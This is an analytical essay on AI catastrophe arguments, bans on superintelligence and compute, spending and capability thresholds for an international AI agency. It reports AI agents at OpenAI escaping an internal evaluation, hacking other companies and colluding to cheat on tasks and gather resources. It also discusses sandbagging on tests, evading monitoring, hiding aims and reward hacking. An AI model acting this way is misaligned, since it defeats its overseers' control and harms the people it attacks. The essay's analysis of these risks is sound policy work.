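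If misconduct is evidence that a model has bad drives, good conduct is at least weak evidence that it doesn't. If a dangerous model had a 10% chance of doing something flagrant in its first year and a safe one had a 1% chance, a flagrant act would multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by ten, while a year without one would lower them by only about 9%. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore reasonably give more weight to a few bad incidents than to a great deal of ordinary politeness, as long as they also treat the politeness as evidence.

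Another dispute is about the book's comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection favored people who had many children, but nobody could have predicted from this that humans would love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can influence motives only through genes, which don't record what a person learns in life, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI models, adjusts every parameter directly. They think training is more like upbringing, and note that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it too. This is a good reason to distrust the evolution analogy, but a child may instead learn to condemn lending only when adults are listening.

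Finally, the two sides disagree about whether developers will get a second chance. The book argues that engineers can test their ideas only while AI is too weak to kill everyone, and that those ideas must then work the first time on an AI that could. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but not others, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. During that period, developers could find and fix problems, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

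Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it makes little difference whether AI develops quickly or slowly if it will kill people once it is powerful enough. For them the question is whether lessons from weak systems still apply to strong ones. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* noted that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions does not by itself make failure likely. That is true, but the example leaves out the change that concerns Yudkowsky and Soares, which is AI becoming more intelligent than its makers.

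Barnett and colleagues say less about what would change their own minds. By their standards, the theory would gain credibility if it correctly predicted failures in existing models, or if someone found specific evidence that models were hiding malicious motives. They already take seriously risks with precedents in existing systems, such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its makers did not intend. But they give no number, test or date, and don't name a policy they would support if they changed their minds.

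Some of the book's defenders reject the demand for evidence. One commenter on a repost of the essay argued that many arguments about AI risk have to rest on logic, because the dangerous behavior may not appear until AI is very capable. The commenter reasoned that if a person can think of a way to deceive the people training a model, a future model might too. The commenter also complained that when researchers produce bad behavior in a laboratory, critics dismiss the setup as artificial.

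The commenter is right that a claim can be true before anyone can test it. Engineers can know that a bridge would collapse under a load it has never carried, but they know this because they have tested steel, and Barnett and colleagues are asking for the equivalent of those tests. A logical argument can show that deception is possible, but it cannot alone support the book's much stronger claim that a mature AI is "vanishingly unlikely" to share human preferences, however its makers train it.

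### The book after one year

The book's first year provided some of the evidence its critics had asked for. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. The agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources.

These events are much more relevant to some parts of the theory than to others. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which is separate from the book, sets out the five main claims of MIRI's case.

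| MIRI's claim | Evidence by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI ability has no ceiling at the human level | Supported in particular fields, such as hacking |
| Superintelligence will very likely pursue goals | Supported for weaker systems, which acted as agents over long periods |
| It will very likely pursue the wrong goals | Some support, but rival theories explain the same events |
| A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal | Untested |
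| Governments can prevent catastrophe with a strong enough response | Untested |

Barnett and colleagues dispute the middle claim most directly, and the cheating does not settle it. The agents' makers presumably wanted honest work, so Yudkowsky can say that they did not get what they trained for. Barnett can reply that training rewarded high scores and the agents pursued them, which is the kind of failure he and his colleagues had called plausible. To tell the two theories apart, researchers would need to find a model that pursued something its training had never rewarded and that people do not usually want.

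Some of the year's events also supported the optimists. According to a description that Yudkowsky and colleagues quote, whole populations of these agents started, ended and restarted over the summer, so the agents did not permanently escape correction. This looks like the middle period that Barnett and colleagues predicted. It is less reassuring that outsiders learned of the problem late. OpenAI made only a partial disclosure at the end of July, and in August the public learned that what had happened was much worse than the first announcements had implied. Developers can correct only the problems they notice, and none of these agents was strong enough to test whether the corrections would work on a superintelligence.

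### Three different complaints

People who call the catastrophe theory unfalsifiable may mean that its supporters make no predictions, that their predictions come too late to be useful, or that no observation would count against the theory.

People who warn of AI catastrophe do make predictions, despite complaints that they don't, and some of their forecasts have dates. Wennerberg quotes Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, who sees perhaps a 20% chance that within a year AI misalignment will have killed or enslaved people or otherwise ended normal life. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Nate Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, and he has not added to his retirement account in a decade (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*).

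When many people doubted that AI would become highly capable and pursue goals, advocates predicted both. People who expected AI to remain a weak or passive tool should give the advocates credit for this. But these predictions do not help the advocates argue against Barnett and his colleagues, whose company depends on AI becoming capable. Both sides expect powerful AI but disagree about whether people will be able to control it.

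The complaint that advocates make no early predictions is largely justified. The book's appendix explains incidents that had already happened, and its central claim about preferences includes no number or date that anyone could check in a weaker system. Dated forecasts of catastrophe help only a little. Nobody would survive to learn from the worst ones if they came true, and uneventful years are weak evidence against them. If the year in Shlegeris's forecast passes without catastrophe, the odds shift by a factor of only about 1.2 toward a rival who had put the chance at 1%. Ten years without catastrophe would only double the odds in favor of such a rival over someone who had said 50%.

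*Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, tried to set an earlier test. It proposed that people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically the same as in June 2025. Valentine admitted to not knowing how to define "basically" the same, and the answer already depends on the measure used. AI agents can do far more than they could in 2025, so by that measure the situation has changed. But Valentine also expected people to keep saying that AGI was just around the corner, and forecasters were saying so again in November 2026, so by that measure it has not.

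The forecast that superintelligence will be safe is also hard to test in advance. If every observation made before someone builds a superintelligence is equally likely whether it would be deadly or safe, then no early evidence can count against either the pessimists or the optimists. This is a strong reply to anyone who is confident that superintelligence will be safe. It is a weaker reply to someone who has no opinion, and it doesn't show that catastrophe is likely.

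This problem applies less to Barnett and his colleagues, because they think present evidence can distinguish the two forecasts. They cite models becoming more controllable from one version to the next, so the outbreaks of 2026 count somewhat against their view. Where the evidence cannot distinguish the forecasts, calling the other side unscientific doesn't help, and people have to decide based on their starting estimates and how bad each mistake would be.

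The theory that a superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone can be falsified, contrary to its critics' most serious complaint. Developers would refute it by building one that left people unharmed for decades. But this test would come too late to guide a treaty, and would kill everyone if the theory were right. Some advocates are also so confident that milder evidence can hardly move them. In April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote, ostensibly as an April Fools' joke, that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Such near-certainty doesn't make the theory unfalsifiable, but it does make it hard to change an advocate's mind with a few good test results.

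However, an advocate could stop asking for a ban without abandoning the theory behind it. Bensinger and colleagues predict extinction if researchers build superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". If researchers developed much better methods, this prediction would no longer apply, though it would not have been proved false.

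## When pause and treaty advocates would lift a ban

Most advocates of a ban on superintelligence say it could end one day, usually once scientists know how to build such a system safely. This condition for lifting the ban is different from a condition for changing their minds. Someone who helps lift a ban after twenty years because researchers have solved alignment has not reversed their position, since they only wanted the ban until then. They would change their mind if they concluded that the world had never needed the ban, or that it was doing more harm than good. Advocates have written much more about how a ban might end than about what would show they were wrong to ask for one.

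### The exits in the campaign texts

The best-known demand is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025 and signed by more than 71,000 people. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last at least until the public strongly supports building it and there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do so safely and keep it under control. These are minimum requirements, so a signer could agree that both had been met and still ask for more. The institute set no deadline and did not specify who would judge whether the requirements had been met, or how.

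The signers disagree about how temporary the prohibition is. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the AI researcher Stuart Russell calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry says that superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If Fry is right, nobody can ever meet the safety condition, so the prohibition would be permanent. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* (Continuations), by another signer, proposes that the United States and China limit the electrical capacity of new data centers, but it states no condition for removing the limit.

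PauseAI would allow training of models above its GPT-4 limit only "if their safety can be guaranteed". Its proposed international agency would decide whether each large training run meets that condition, and would hold periodic meetings about progress in safety research. PauseAI warns against relying entirely on tests of the models, but its proposal sets no other standard for a guarantee. It says even a safe superintelligence would need strong democratic control. PauseAI accepts that alignment may be impossible, in which case "we should never allow training of such systems".

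The most detailed text is MIRI's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of PauseAI's limit, and require American and Chinese inspectors to approve any run above 10^22. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The ban would cover any system with that ability, however well-behaved, so governments would have to amend the treaty before anyone could build one.

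Scher and colleagues suggest when a ban might be lifted. Alignment researchers would need a "years-long track record" of solving problems, and experts would have to agree that their methods work on superintelligence. Lifting the ban would also require strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The draft treaty's articles on revision and duration include none of these conditions, and Scher and colleagues say the details remain open to debate.

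The United States and China, the only initial members of the treaty's Executive Council, would both have to agree to end the ban. All parties would meet every three years to review the treaty, but it has no end date, so it would stay in force if the two governments disagreed. Tightening the rules would be easier than loosening them. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately lower a limit for thirty days, but either government could veto a proposal to raise one. A country could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and the remaining parties could still use force if it tried to build superintelligence.

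In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, gives no conditions for lifting the ban. Miotti wants the ban because there is "no technical solution in sight" for controlling AI that is much smarter than people. Miotti adds that even if a scientist found a solution, another company or country could rush ahead without using it. On this reasoning, the world would need both a safe method and a way to make everyone adopt it.

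In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. By their summary, it would permanently ban building superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency is "up and running" with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. That condition would be easy to verify, but it depends on the government's readiness rather than the safety of AI, so the agency could end the pause within a year by adopting weak rules.

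Sanders said in a press release that he wanted to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), but the permanent part of the bill goes further. The summary's definition also covers controllable systems if they match human performance across a broad range of tasks. It might even cover models already on sale. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, which the company's president said could be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

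Six months earlier, Sanders had written a moratorium with clearer terms for ending it. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. This makes clear who would have to act and how, but not what evidence should persuade them. Congress could also repeal the superintelligence ban, as it can any law, but the summary mentions no finding that should lead it to do so.

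### What would count as scientific consensus

A survey could show whether there is a "broad scientific consensus". Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI outperformed people at every task. Governments could declare a consensus once, say, 90% of such researchers put the chance below 1%.

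Anyone measuring agreement among researchers would first have to decide whom to ask. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, who know the newest systems best but also have the most to gain from building them. About 70,000 people attend the top conferences, but many of them have probably never worked on a leading model or on alignment. The wording of the question would matter too. In the survey that Yudkowsky criticized, respondents gave much later dates when asked about "occupations" than when asked about "tasks". The Statement's signers also want agreement that superintelligence *will* be built safely, which depends on who builds it and how carefully. Researchers could judge that only for a particular project whose plans they had seen.

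An expert panel would have time to study those plans. Governments already rely on one for climate science, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist who signed the Statement, chairs a similar effort for AI, the International AI Safety Report. His approval would influence other signers, but Hardin quotes him as wanting AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even when someone tries to misuse them. Few technologies meet that standard, and a panel that adopted it might never approve anything.

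Public support is easier to measure, but the signers don't say which public they mean or how large a majority they want. In an American poll that the institute released with the Statement, 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable (Fortune, 2025), and only 5% supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because someone can want both regulation and a race. If people can read one poll so differently, they will probably disagree about when there is enough public support.

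### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a temporary slowdown in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* calls this scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation rather than a forecast. Co-author Thomas Larsen said that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, explained the plan in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). In the mid-2030s, the two countries would pause at AI that outperforms the best human experts and use it to help with alignment research. If alignment remained unsolved, they could continue the pause indefinitely, so 2040 is not a deadline. Each government would regulate its own companies and check on the others, so no single body would decide when to resume development. Kokotajlo doubts that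 human researchers could solve alignment in a decade. He thinks a billion fast AI researchers plausibly could in a few years, but only if they were aligned and not deceiving anyone.

Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A, and he supports it because he thinks every alternative is worse. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They don't name an acceptable limit, but they say society takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, which suggests a limit below 0.1%. Two advocates could therefore agree about the state of alignment research and still disagree about whether to lift a ban.

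Evidence that a much longer pause could last might lead the authors to abandon Plan A. One of them told a reader that their "Plan S", a complete and permanent pause, might be even better. According to hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, they prefer Plan A because a permanent pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades and the risk of a secret project grows with time. Neither reason would apply if a pause seemed likely to hold and inspectors could reliably find secret projects. Another reader wanted to stop researchers from sharing their discoveries. An author replied that they were open to stricter rules of this kind if there were the political will and a way to limit the harm.

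If the deal failed, the plan would also have governments destroy the data centers they had built since signing it, because otherwise the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. This is a precaution in case others break the deal, not a test of whether it was a good idea. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, urges readers to ask whether politicians with other proposals have a vision as good as Plan A. A better plan might change his mind, but he and his critics would have to agree on what makes a plan better.

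### What would show that a ban was a mistake

A stall in AI progress is the clearest condition under which an advocate has said he would be wrong. A reader of Astral Codex Ten quoted Alexander as writing that if AI is on track for only a few "cool gee-whiz" innovations in the 2040s, "then I'm wrong about everything". Alexander added that none of it would really matter in that case. Another reader objected that slowing AI would then have delayed useful inventions for no reason. A third wanted the plan to explain how it would change if recursive self-improvement stalled.

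One skeptical reader gave more precise conditions for changing sides, promising to support some kind of international agreement if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10%, put more than 20% of workers out of a job, or created a security threat far worse than any so far, such as a bioweapon an AI had developed in a laboratory. Advocates could change their own minds if AI failed to reach the same thresholds. Plan A's scenario has the economy growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, even with the slowdown. If growth were still below 10% in 2033 and governments had not imposed a much stricter ban, Plan A would have been badly wrong about AI.

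Advocates more often name events that would strengthen their case. In *The Feasibility of a Pause*, PauseAI expects mass unemployment and AI incidents to win people over, and wants to be ready when a warning shot happens. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026), Miotti argued that governments should not wait for another warning shot. If such incidents are evidence for a ban, years without them should count at least slightly against it.

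Some advocates expect little warning, so years without incident reassure them less. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in March 2023 that the key thresholds might not be obvious, a view close to his fire alarm argument. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Aaron Scher of MIRI compares AI development to driving toward a cliff in fog. If the drive feels the same at every distance from the edge, the driver can't use a calm or alarming stretch to judge how close the edge is.

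A successful ban would also prevent people from finding out whether it was necessary, because nobody would build superintelligence and learn whether it was safe. Supporters could credit the ban for every year without a catastrophe. Evidence about the safety of superintelligence could come only from weaker systems. The MIRI treaty would largely freeze the development of general AI models, while Plan A would let it continue and make companies publish nearly everything about how they train them. Plan A would therefore give people a better chance of learning that the danger was smaller than the plan assumes, but it would also bring the world closer to that danger.

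Advocates might also learn that a ban does not work. Scher judges a treaty by whether it prevents the danger, whether countries can verify it, and what its drawbacks are, and admits that a ban on AI research looks hard to verify. Without such a ban, better methods would soon undermine the limits on computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10^22 operations, the largest allowed without approval, could match today's run of 10^24 in just over four years.

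Inspectors could check whether banned research was continuing by testing models that developers had trained legally. If models from small training runs kept improving as fast as they did before the ban, the research ban would be failing. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. This is close to a condition for ending the treaty, but they don't say how much cheating would justify it. Miotti thinks monitoring could become impossible within a few years as hardware improves, and uses this as a reason to hurry. It is also a reason to doubt that a ban would last.

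Nora Belrose opposes a global pause, arguing in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that it would require institutions powerful enough to make permanent tyranny much more likely. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse the power to monitor chips and track researchers. But they say that without a treaty, between one and ten people would probably control superintelligence, which they consider far more dangerous. This suggests that they should change their minds if a treaty would concentrate power more than the AI race would, but they don't say what evidence would show this.

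The draft treaty's safeguard against the misuse of force is weak. A member could attack a facility if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence there, and the Executive Council would later review whether the attack was necessary. Since the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

### Who has to prove what

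Belrose argues that because governments don't pause most new technologies, people who want to pause AI must justify doing so. Russell puts the burden on developers, who themselves say their technology could cause human extinction. If a mistake could kill everyone, governments have reason to treat AI differently from most technologies, but the main dispute is over how likely that is. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, also objects that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. States have done something similar, however. Scher and colleagues mention an international agreement against laser weapons designed to blind people, although it doesn't ban testing them.

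A more serious objection is that developers may never be able to prove superintelligence safe. PauseAI admits this possibility, and Kokotajlo points out that a misaligned AI might hide its aims during tests. PauseAI's list of precedents doesn't show that a pause would be temporary, because it includes agreements that their supporters never expected to lift, such as those against ozone-destroying chemicals, biological weapons and human cloning.

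Advocates can reply that companies may not sell a new drug or run a nuclear reactor until a regulator agrees that it is safe enough. Casar complained that the most advanced AI is less regulated than the average food truck. The comparison with drugs and reactors is a good argument for making developers prove safety, but drug regulation also has features that the campaign texts lack. Drug regulators don't require a guarantee of safety, and they approve drugs with serious side effects if the benefits are greater. They tell companies in advance what kinds of trials they expect, and in the United States they aim to decide most cases within about a year.

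A failed drug trial harms some of the volunteers, but a failed trial of superintelligence might harm everyone, so advocates can reasonably ask for stronger evidence than a drug company has to provide. They would still need to describe a test that a safe system could pass.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has long warned about AI risk, thinks waiting for proof could be a mistake. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only the interests of people alive today count.

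A rough calculation illustrates when a ban could end. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. Suppose a safe superintelligence could prevent nearly all of those deaths. If another year of research would lower the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 18%, waiting would be better for people alive today. Once a year of research lowers it by less than about 0.6 percentage points, building would be better for them. Someone who also counts future generations would wait much longer, since extinction would prevent those generations from ever existing. People who share the same values would still have to agree on estimates of the risk, which nobody yet knows how to measure.

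Few of the advocates' conditions are specific. Outsiders could easily check whether the conditions for ending the Sanders-Casar pause had been met, but they would learn little about whether AI had become safe. MIRI's condition of a years-long record in alignment research could become testable if MIRI listed the problems researchers would have to solve. Alexander's admission that a stall would prove him wrong comes closest to a symmetric condition, but it needs a measure and an earlier date. The skeptical reader's growth and unemployment figures would provide the measure.

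## The thresholds named for an international AI agency

Supporters of an IAEA-style agency have to say when it should begin to act. For many of them, reaching that point would also change their minds about regulation. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's leaders opposed licenses and audits for ordinary AI systems and wanted international inspectors only for systems above a certain threshold. Where that threshold is set therefore determines what evidence would move them from opposing heavy regulation to supporting it.

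### What the proponents asked for

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international authority over any project above "a certain capability (or resources like compute) threshold". The authority would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely companies could deploy their models. Companies would first adopt some of these measures voluntarily, and national governments would then impose them. The three gave no number for the threshold. In a Twitter post reproduced by CriptoTendencias, Altman added that regulation should not constrain AI below a "high capability threshold".

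According to Swell AI's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman*, Altman said on the All-In podcast in May 2024 that he wanted international safety tests for any model with a reasonable chance of being able to improve itself recursively, or to design and deploy a biological weapon on its own. The tests would apply whether or not anyone intended to use the model that way. He did not think GPT-4 posed a material threat of this kind, but he expected later systems to do so in less than "decades and decades", adding "I may be wrong about this".

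One of the hosts objected that OpenAI could afford to comply with such an agency but startups could not. Altman replied that he would be fine with a rule covering only models trained on computers that cost more than $10 billion or $100 billion. He chose these figures to spare small companies, and did not claim that AI becomes dangerous at either threshold.

Altman's enthusiasm for regulation has varied. In 2025 he warned that overly tight regulation could hold the United States back (RTHK, *ChatGPT head calls for urgent AI regulation*, 2026). In February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that the world "urgently" needed to regulate AI and could set up a body like the IAEA to coordinate the work (Arab News, *OpenAI’s Altman says world ‘urgently’ needs AI regulation*, 2026).

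Other proponents have been vaguer about timing. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told the Guardian in October 2023 that the world might one day need an equivalent of the IAEA to audit AI systems, but that it should start with a scientific panel like the one on climate change. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in June 2023 that he would favor an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, though "only member states can create it", according to The New Arab's *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*. VOA reported that he admired the IAEA as a "very solid, knowledge-based institution", which is a reason to copy its design but doesn't indicate when to create the new agency.

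By September 2026, Guterres was calling for guardrails and cooperation and warning that voluntary pauses would fail if only a few countries joined (Global Issues, *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly*, 2026). In his farewell address to the General Assembly, he called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. That week, Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026).

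Twenty-two leaders and ministers, from 20 countries and the European Commission, signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its most concrete request is that UN members explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". It does not define the thresholds, and crossing one would lead only to a meeting. Neither the United States nor China was among the original signers.

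### Compute

An agency can estimate a training run's computation from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. For example, 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, would complete 10^26 operations in about 29 days. They would also draw well over 100 megawatts, so inspectors could check a company's account against its chip purchases and electricity use. The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a company knows before training begins whether its model will exceed it, so an agency can act before a dangerous system exists.

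The main weakness is that developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less computation. If the efficiency of training improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years the computation needed for an ability that once took 10^26 operations is:

Computation needed = 10^26 / g^t

The estimate that Scher and colleagues cite for their draft treaty corresponds to a g of 3. The true figure is uncertain and could change as AI takes over more of the research, so the table also includes a slower and a faster rate.

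| Years after setting the limit | Twofold yearly gain | Threefold yearly gain | Fivefold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^23 |

With a threefold gain each year, the same ability takes about a ninth of the computation after two years. A company with about 11,000 of the chips in the example could then match in a month what once required 100,000, and an agency with a fixed limit of 10^26 would have no authority over it.

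According to Fortune (2025), Altman said OpenAI had cut the cost of each unit of intelligence more than tenfold a year for five years, a much faster improvement than the threefold estimate for training. But his figure appears to be for the cost of using AI, which also falls when chips get cheaper or companies run models more efficiently, so it should not replace the training estimate.

An agency could cut its limit by two-thirds every year to keep up, but it would then have to inspect more and more companies and universities, including many whose models were harmless. OpenAI wanted to leave such developers alone, but a dangerous capability is still dangerous when a small company can afford it.

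Developers can also get around a compute threshold without any general gain in efficiency. They can train a small model on a larger model's answers, which gives it much of the larger model's ability for a fraction of the computation. They can also let a finished model work longer on each problem, which improves its results without adding to its training compute.

### Spending

Altman's figures of $10 billion and $100 billion refer to the price of the computers, not the cost of a training run. A three-month run on a $10 billion computer that lasts four years uses up only about $600 million of its value. An agency would have to decide which of the two to count, and how to treat a company that rents its chips or gets them from a government at a discount.

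A spending threshold also becomes outdated faster than a compute threshold, because a dollar buys more computation each year. If each year a dollar buys a third more and training becomes three times as efficient, the cost of reaching a given ability falls by three quarters a year. After three years, a model that once needed a $10 billion computer would need one costing about $160 million, which the startups that Altman wanted to spare could afford.

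### Measured capability

A capability threshold addresses the danger directly. For biological weapons, testers can measure how much a model helps novices with harmless laboratory tasks, as in Karnofsky's proposal. For cyberattacks, they can let an AI agent try to break into copies of real networks. For autonomy, they can test whether a system can evade monitoring or keep operating after someone tries to stop it. For automated AI research, they can compare a system's work with that of human researchers on the same problems.

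A model may underperform on a test, either deliberately or because the testers used it badly. Testing may also come too late, because a company can test a model only after training at least part of it, and by then someone might steal it or it might escape. The tests themselves can also cause harm. The OpenAI agents that hacked other companies in July 2026 broke out during an internal evaluation. One victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, counted about 17,600 of their actions over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

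Fixed lists of capabilities also become outdated. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says this has happened with Anthropic's own voluntary rules. He warns that requirements that matter very little can take up 95% of a company's compliance effort, while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. Altman gave a similar reason for preferring an agency to detailed laws, which he expected to be wrong within twelve months. An agency can revise its list faster than a legislature, but its threshold is less specific because nobody can know in advance what it will decide is dangerous.

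Amodei's proposal, which is mainly for the United States, uses both compute and capability. It would require every model above a compute threshold to undergo outside testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that failed. Because compute would determine only which models to test, a threshold that was somewhat too low would make some companies undergo an unnecessary test but would not by itself block their models. A threshold that was too high would still miss dangerous models.

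### Rate of progress

OpenAI's 2023 proposal also suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year, with the new agency enforcing the limit. It didn't give a rate or the unit of capability that a yearly limit needs. Benchmark scores are a poor unit because they level off once models answer nearly every question correctly, even if capability keeps growing.

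The agency could instead measure the length of the tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. If this length doubled every four months, it would grow about a thousandfold in three years and four months. Limiting it to one doubling a year would stretch the same growth over ten years. Safety researchers would have more time, but the systems would end up just as capable, so the agency would still need a separate rule for when to stop.

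A company could comply with such a limit in public while keeping stronger models for its own use, so inspectors would need access to unreleased systems. Amodei's proposed speed limit on automated AI research is meant to restrict one cause of rapid progress instead of measuring progress itself.

### What happened when AI reached the thresholds

Developers have almost certainly passed the lower of Altman's two spending figures, since the largest AI data centers now cost tens of billions of dollars. Companies rarely reveal how much of a data center they used to train a particular model, so outsiders can't be sure when this happened. It is harder to tell whether anyone has passed the higher figure. In Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, an interviewer mentions a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI, but that money is for the whole company rather than a single computer.

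AI has partly met Altman's capability conditions. In 2024 he wanted an agency to ensure that AI systems would not "escape and recursively self-improve". OpenAI's agents have since escaped, and AI systems do part of the research that produces their successors, though people still direct it. Amodei wrote in 2026 that serious biological risks might soon follow the cyber risks, which implies that he did not think the biological risks had fully arrived.

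Altman renewed his call for an agency five months before the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in cannot have prompted it. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that AI companies in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Aguirre says Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue asked the council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. None of these requires an agency that can inspect a company without its consent or block a model.

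In November, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), along with six governments and several other companies. The signers promised to create a common framework for evaluating models, publish results that are not sensitive, and meet safety standards set or recognized by national authorities, under those authorities' oversight. These commitments are close to the early steps OpenAI described in 2023, when it expected companies and countries to act before an international agency did, but they are still far from creating an agency with its own powers.

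Altman asked for more regulation as AI became more capable. He did not raise his threshold, but he never tied his request to the figures he had given. Amodei did say that a condition had been met: Anthropic had supported only transparency rules while the risks were unclear, and he now wanted binding rules because "the risks are clearly here". He added that governments might need tougher measures than the ones he proposed if the most powerful systems came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than airplanes. But he gave no test for telling when that had happened.

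### Whether AI can be inspected like nuclear material

Nuclear material is much easier to inspect than AI would be. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount doesn't change from year to year. Plutonium is also hard to make, whereas a thief could copy a trained AI model onto a few hard drives. The chips used to train AI models also have many harmless uses.

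Supporters can reply that an agency would mostly need to track the training of new models, which takes large numbers of specialized chips. A few factories, most in Taiwan, make nearly all the most advanced ones. OpenAI relied on this kind of tracking in its proposal, writing that records of compute and energy use gave "some hope" that an agency could work. This reply is good for the largest training runs of the next few years, but it is weaker for chips that companies have already bought and does not help once someone has stolen a finished model.

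The IAEA's record is mixed. Quartz points out that North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors and left the agency in 1994, and that by 2019 the IAEA was struggling to keep up with inspections because of budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology. Inspectors had found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium in 1992, 14 years before the country's first nuclear test, but governments failed to stop the weapons program. An AI agency might give much less warning, because a country that already had enough chips could train a new model within months.

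The IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after the first atomic bombs. If the computation needed for a given AI ability fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of about 500,000 over twelve years, and negotiators who took that long could not use the compute threshold they had started with.

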